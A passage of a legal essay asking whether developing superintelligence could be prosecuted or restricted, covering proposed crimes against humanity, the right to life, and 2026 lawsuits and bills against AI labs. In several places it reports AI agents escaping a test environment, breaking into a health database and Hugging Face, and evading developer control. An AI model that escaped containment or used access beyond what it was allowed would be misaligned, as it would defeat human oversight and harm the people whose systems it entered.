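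An absolute ban on risking extinction would not work if every available choice carried some risk. In the same debate as Killean, the law professor Darryl Robinson argues that an activity with heavy environmental impacts may sometimes be the least harmful option. Likewise, an extinction law should probably allow a person to take a risk that lowers the total danger. If the world faced a 12 per cent chance of extinction without the executive's project and 10 per cent with it, punishing her would be foolish. But every company will claim that its project lowers the danger, so the law should require good evidence. A promise of profits or longer lives should not be enough to justify the risk, because the people she endangers have not agreed to take it.

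### Whether states would agree

The history of ecocide gives some idea of how long it can take to establish a new international crime. The Swedish prime minister Olof Palme used the word at a United Nations conference in 1972. In 1985 Benjamin Whitaker, a UN special rapporteur, recommended including ecocide in the definition of genocide, even where people caused the damage through criminal negligence. The UN sub-commission that debated the idea rejected it. That rejection is further evidence against reading recklessness into the Genocide Convention as it stands.

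In September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute. Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the amendment was still pending in late November 2026. It needs the votes of two-thirds of the ICC's members, or 84 countries if all 125 are counted. If adopted, it would bind only the states that accept it, and the court could not apply it to the nationals or territory of states that do not. A similar amendment on AI would therefore not bind the United States or China without their agreement.

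Ecocide is one of several proposed amendments awaiting a decision. A December 2024 report by the ICC Assembly of States Parties lists proposals from seven countries, including Mexico's 2009 proposal to make the use of nuclear weapons a war crime. States have still not agreed to criminalise the use of weapons designed for mass killing, so they are unlikely to agree soon to punish people for training AI.

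The campaign to make ecocide a crime has had more success elsewhere. By one campaign group's count, twelve countries have adopted ecocide or an equivalent offence, and Mauritius joined them in April 2026. In The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, the campaigner Jojo Mehta says that 46 states voted on recognising ecocide at a conservation congress in October 2025 and only a handful objected. The objectors included the oil producers Norway, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The European Union has required its members to punish some conduct "comparable to 'ecocide'", and the Council of Europe has opened a convention on environmental crime for signature.

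A law against endangering humanity could spread in the same way, starting in national parliaments. Mauritius could protect its own reefs with a law against ecocide, but a Mauritian law on superintelligence would do little about a training run in California. The countries with the most advanced laboratories would have to pass such a law, and their companies would object that rivals elsewhere could continue. McKinnon also accepts that adding postericide could be a mistake if it made international criminal law even more fragile. That risk is a serious reason not to start with the ICC, since several countries are leaving it and the United States is trying to dismantle it.

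### The crimes compared

| Crime | Required victim | State of mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | A national, ethnical, racial or religious group | Special intent to destroy the group | One of five listed acts, such as killing a member |
| Extermination | A civilian population under attack | Intent to kill and knowledge of the attack | Deaths that form part of a mass killing |
| Omnicide (proposed) | Humanity | Intent to destroy humanity | Destruction of humanity, unless the law also punishes attempts |
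| Postericide (proposed) | Humanity | Intent or recklessness | Danger of near extinction |
| Ecocide (proposed) | The environment | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood of damage, and reckless disregard if the act is otherwise lawful | Danger of severe damage |

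## Regulation without proof of genocidal intent

States would need years to agree on a new crime, but they may not need one to restrict dangerous AI. Other laws already protect people's lives, health and property from those who endanger them unintentionally. Campaigners and American states have begun to use some of these laws against AI companies, and legislators in two countries have proposed banning superintelligence. None of these laws or proposals requires victims to belong to a protected group or developers to have special intent.

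| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who can bring it | Earliest point at which it applies | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention, duty to prevent | A genocide that the state failed to prevent | Another party, unless a reservation blocks it | Interim orders before judgment, but no breach until genocide or a related crime begins | A declaration, orders, reparation |
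| Right to life | A foreseeable threat to life that the state failed to address | People affected, and sometimes other states | Before any deaths, if the threat is real and close enough | Compensation, changes in the law |
| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with public health, safety or property | Public lawyers, and some private groups | Before the harm, if it is probable enough | An order to stop |
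| Ban on superintelligence | A breach of the ban | The government | Before anyone builds the system | Whatever the legislation provides |
| Ordinary criminal law | Usually a death or injury, caused at least negligently | Prosecutors | Usually after the harm | Prison, fines |

### A duty based on precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concludes that international law obliges states to deal with AI as a threat to human existence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, wrote it because they had found almost nothing on the question.

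Scientists do not agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally accept that the chance is not zero. Existing law does little about this risk. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems as an unacceptable risk but does not directly address extinction. Neither does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. California's legislature passed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

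Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. States developed the principle mainly for environmental problems. Druzin and his colleagues argue that it has become a general principle of international law, which would make it binding on every state, and that it now covers any existential risk to humanity.

The precautionary principle alone does not tell a state whom it must protect, so the argument also relies on the right to life in human rights law. That right forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats to their lives. If a state must protect life and may not use uncertainty as an excuse for waiting, it must regulate AI now to reduce the risk of extinction.

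This fits the government in case D much better than the Genocide Convention does. The people below the cracked dam have the same right to life whether the owner is careless or wants them dead. The right belongs to individuals, so it applies even though an AI catastrophe would kill everyone instead of one nation.

### How uncertain the danger may be

A risk that is merely "not zero" is too low a threshold for a legal duty, because a state that had to act on every conceivable danger could do nothing else. Precaution can also count against a ban on advanced AI, since a ban might delay a vaccine against a pathogen that would otherwise kill millions.

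Most versions of the principle avoid this by requiring some evidence. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a state sponsoring seabed mining must not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". AI probably meets that standard. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It also says these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or higher, but that figure seems to come from a second survey it cites, since the first only asked people whether they agreed with a statement. In July 2026 agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment, which is better evidence that developers can lose control of a system, though not that losing control would kill everyone.

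The claim that precaution is already binding law is harder to defend. The appeals body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide the point in 1998, in a dispute over beef hormones in which the United States argued that precaution was only an "approach". The seabed judges of 2011 saw a trend towards making it customary law, which implies that it wasn't yet. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of the care that states must take to avoid significant harm to the environment. That opinion helps the argument, but it concerns only the environment. Extending precaution to software is the most original part of the argument and the part a government would attack first.

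States might have a duty to regulate dangerous AI even without proof of genocidal intent, because human rights judges have used the right to life to protect people from uncertain dangers. In 1991 experts warned the authorities in Istanbul that methane could explode at a rubbish tip beside a slum. Nobody dealt with the gas, and in 1993 an explosion buried part of the slum and killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the victims' right to life, even though nobody had intended to kill them.

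The same court went further in January 2025, in a case about decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples. Scientists could not say how far the pollution had affected any particular resident. The judges held that Italy still had a duty to protect the residents, and explicitly linked that duty to precaution.

Both dangers were physically present, though, and people understood roughly how they worked. A superintelligence does not exist yet. The closest comparison is a complaint that thousands of Dutch people made to the UN Human Rights Committee over plans to base American nuclear cruise missiles in the Netherlands. In 1993 the committee refused to consider the merits because the plans had not put the complainants' lives in imminent danger. A nuclear war would have killed many of them, and experts took the possibility seriously. An applicant complaining about AI would have to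 show a more imminent danger. The executive's 10 per cent figure would be useful evidence if other experts supported it.

### Whether the duty reaches private developers

Human rights treaties bind states, so the duty does not apply directly to the executive in case A, and nobody could prosecute her for violating the right to life. But if her work threatens people, her government must protect them, just as it must protect them from a negligent factory owner. In the Italian case, private individuals and criminal groups dumped the waste, and Italy was responsible for not stopping them.

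The duty may extend to people abroad. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2018 that states should regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere. Training a model in California that endangers people in Lagos would fit that description. The committee's interpretation is influential but not binding, and the United States has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside its territory. That objection is much weaker when the risk is human extinction, because everyone in the United States would also be in danger.

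A state that accepted the duty would still have a wide choice of how to fulfil it, since judges rarely tell governments which law to pass. One government might ban superintelligence and another might only require outside audits, and both could claim to be regulating. Campaigners who won the argument might therefore get much less than a halt to development.

### Who could enforce it

The two countries with the most advanced AI laboratories have again limited their legal exposure. The United States ratified the Covenant but declared that its courts could not apply it directly, and it has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

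Britain is more exposed, as it was under the Genocide Convention. Someone in London could sue the government in a British court under the Human Rights Act for failing to regulate Google DeepMind, and then take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Britain. In the Naples case, the judges gave Italy two years to introduce a proper strategy. The court could conceivably give Britain a similar order, but the applicant would first have to show that she was a victim, which was the difficulty for the Dutch.

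The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what states must do about AI. The court's climate opinion began as a campaign by law students in the Pacific, which Vanuatu then took to the General Assembly. No state can veto such a request, and the American and Chinese reservations to the Genocide Convention would not matter. The question could cover human rights law and precaution without mentioning genocide. The opinion would not be binding, but national judges might rely on it.

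Governments will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. CNA's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports a warning given on 7 September by Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. He also said that people faced "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" threats to their rights. Türk cannot give orders to states, but his warning helps a claimant because a state's duty to protect life depends on what its authorities knew or should have known, and he is the United Nations' most senior human rights official.

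### The San Francisco lawsuit

The most direct attempt to stop AI development is the San Francisco lawsuit, which Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed on 12 November 2026. The defendants are seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

Nagle explains in *Just the Docs* that the plaintiffs bring a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, on the theory that the companies are creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a passable road. The Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs challenge any unlawful business practice, and these plaintiffs rely on the alleged nuisance to show that the companies' practices are unlawful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,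 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), those practices include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and the pursuit of superintelligence.

The plaintiffs want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the most advanced systems they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable AI. The order would not affect current products, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out. The plaintiffs are not asking for damages, which private parties cannot win under this law.

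The advocacy groups must still show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue an insurer under the same law after the association spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The companies will probably reply that some of these groups exist to campaign against AI, so they have diverted nothing.

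Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. None had filed an answer in court a day after the suit began, and no judge appears to have ruled on the request since.

### Warnings as evidence of a known danger

The developers' warnings about extinction would help their defence in a genocide trial, but in a nuisance case it is enough that they knew of the danger. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The companies were liable because they had known the paint was hazardous when they promoted it, even though they had no wish to poison children.

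The plaintiffs therefore fill the opening pages of their complaint with quotations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that there was about a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". A Google DeepMind paper listed the permanent destruction of humanity among the possible harms. Two days before the plaintiffs filed, Anthropic amended the document it must give investors before selling shares to the public. As Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes that document, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

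Some of these quotations are stronger evidence than others. The warning to investors is strong evidence in one respect, because a company can be liable for misleading investors and its lawyers will have checked every line. But lawyers also tell companies to list every risk they can think of, and this warning describes how large the damage could be, not how likely it is. Amodei's figure includes outcomes short of extinction. The weakest quotation is Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, which sounds at least partly like a joke. Each statement is also evidence mainly against the company whose officer made it, so Elon Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon is not an admission by Google.

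The executive in case A would be vulnerable here because she quantified the danger and continued. Her hope protects her from a charge of genocide, but it would not rebut a claim that she knew of the danger.

### Stopping a nuisance before it happens

Most nuisance cases concern a smell, a noise or a pollutant that is already bothering people, and knowing about a danger is not the same as causing a nuisance. The plaintiffs say in their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, that they should not have to wait for a mass-casualty event.

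Courts sometimes act before anyone is harmed. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a chemical waste site that a company had opened above an abandoned coal mine in the village of Wilsonville. The chemicals had not yet harmed anyone, but the judges thought it highly probable that they would. One of the judges, Howard Ryan, wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is more severe. If a court applied that reasoning to a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, the plaintiffs would have a strong case.

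An injunction would still be hard to get. Ryan was writing only for himself, and Illinois decisions don't bind judges in California, who have generally wanted a future nuisance to be at least probable. The injunction would also freeze the most advanced work of five companies, whereas the Wilsonville order closed one site. A judge would have to decide, perhaps for years, how to measure whether a new model is "more capable" than an old one.

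The plaintiffs can say that the nuisance has already begun, because AI agents have broken into a government health database and other systems. That makes their case on liability much stronger, but it may weaken their argument for a freeze. A judge who wants to stop agents from escaping can order better containment and monitoring, and let the companies continue. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) finds the evidence of safety problems substantial, but criticizes the plaintiffs for treating an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. Doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, provided that trials and monitoring keep the risk acceptable.

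The companies can also argue that elected politicians should make this decision. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, which suggests that legislators expected development to continue. The plaintiffs could answer that requiring a company to report a danger does not authorise it to create one. I expect a judge would be more receptive to this answer than to the request for a freeze.

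### Lawsuits by state governments

Public officials can sue more easily because they do not have to show that they lost money. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in the same court four days after the nonprofits did, also for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office describes the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as one of at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. Bonta can point to attacks that took place, so he does not need a forecast of extinction.

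OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. He also complained that Bonta had singled out OpenAI over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be fair, but it is awkward in a case about known dangers, and the nonprofits suing the other laboratories may well quote it.

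Florida sued earlier, on 1 June, over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is suing Altman personally as well as OpenAI. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times reported in November that the request was still pending. OpenAI had responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

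Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They accuse the company of exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Hindustan Times reports that they have also asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This is close to what people worried about extinction want. It is also a strange remedy for a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice, and OpenAI's lawyers will presumably object that an order should match the harm.

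A settlement might achieve more than a judgment. A company sued by ten attorneys general could settle by agreeing to independent inspections, as tobacco companies accepted limits on their advertising in 1998. Nobody has reported such an offer.

### Bills to prohibit superintelligence

Legislators can ban superintelligence directly, without fitting it into the law of nuisance or human rights. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill that would ban it in Britain and require the government to promote an international agreement banning it everywhere. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls the bill the first of its kind in the world and reports that more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. Miotti is not a neutral source, since he runs ControlAI, the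 campaign group behind the bill.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban. Miotti's group has given congressional offices its own draft bill, which would not restrict other AI development.

A ban would solve several of the problems with the liability argument. Developers would know in advance what is illegal, so punishing someone who broke the ban would not be retroactive. A prosecutor or regulator would have to prove that a company had done the forbidden work, but not what its executives intended. A state could also use a ban to meet the duty that Druzin and his colleagues describe.

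Neither proposal appears to have become law. British bills from members outside the government seldom pass unless ministers give them parliamentary time, and Burnham has not publicly done so. The American proposal is somewhat more likely to pass than before, because Boston 25 News reports that the Democrats won back Congress in November while stressing the need to regulate AI. But the president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. The Trump administration has so far avoided large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to China. Vice President J. D. Vance told AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but that falls short of supporting a ban.

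Opponents' most common objection is competition with China. Miotti answers that superintelligence would threaten every country wherever it was built, so winning the race would not make the winner safe. He proposes a coalition of states that ban it at home and deter others from building it, using Western control over advanced chips to verify compliance. This answer is reasonable if a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, but a government that thinks it could control one has much less reason to accept the argument.

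Drafting the ban would be difficult too. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. A company would reply that its system is controllable, and nobody could prove otherwise until the system was running, by which time it would be too late to prevent it. A workable ban would have to forbid something inspectors can check beforehand, such as training runs above a certain amount of computing power or systems that direct their own improvement. Any such limit would probably prohibit some harmless research, and engineers would look for ways to reach the same abilities without crossing it.

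Miotti thinks the slower pace that Amodei and Altman want would only postpone the danger, which is true if nobody ever learns how to control superintelligence. If researchers need ten more years to learn it, a ten-year delay would be very valuable.

### Ordinary criminal charges

Prosecutors can already charge people whose carelessness kills. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. Nobody at the company intended the fire. The fine was under $4 million and prosecutors charged no executives, so the case is a mixed precedent for deterring the heads of AI companies.

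The economist Dean Baker wants AI executives to face ordinary criminal liability. He expects state prosecutors to bring the cases because he doesn't trust the Justice Department under Trump to do it. In Common Dreams, he also claims that each of the disasters he imagines, such as hacked traffic lights, is millions of times more likely than extinction. That can be true only if the chance of extinction is below one in a million, far lower than the executives' own estimates.

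Baker, like McKinnon, uses the analogy of drunk driving. Some states have a general offence of endangering other people. In New York, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury to someone else. The more serious version covers a grave risk of death created with depraved indifference to human life. Neither version requires anyone to be hurt. As written, this law describes the executive in case A better than anything in the Genocide Convention, although a prosecutor would have to prove that the risk was real, not merely that she believed in it. California, where she is most likely to work, has no general offence of this kind.
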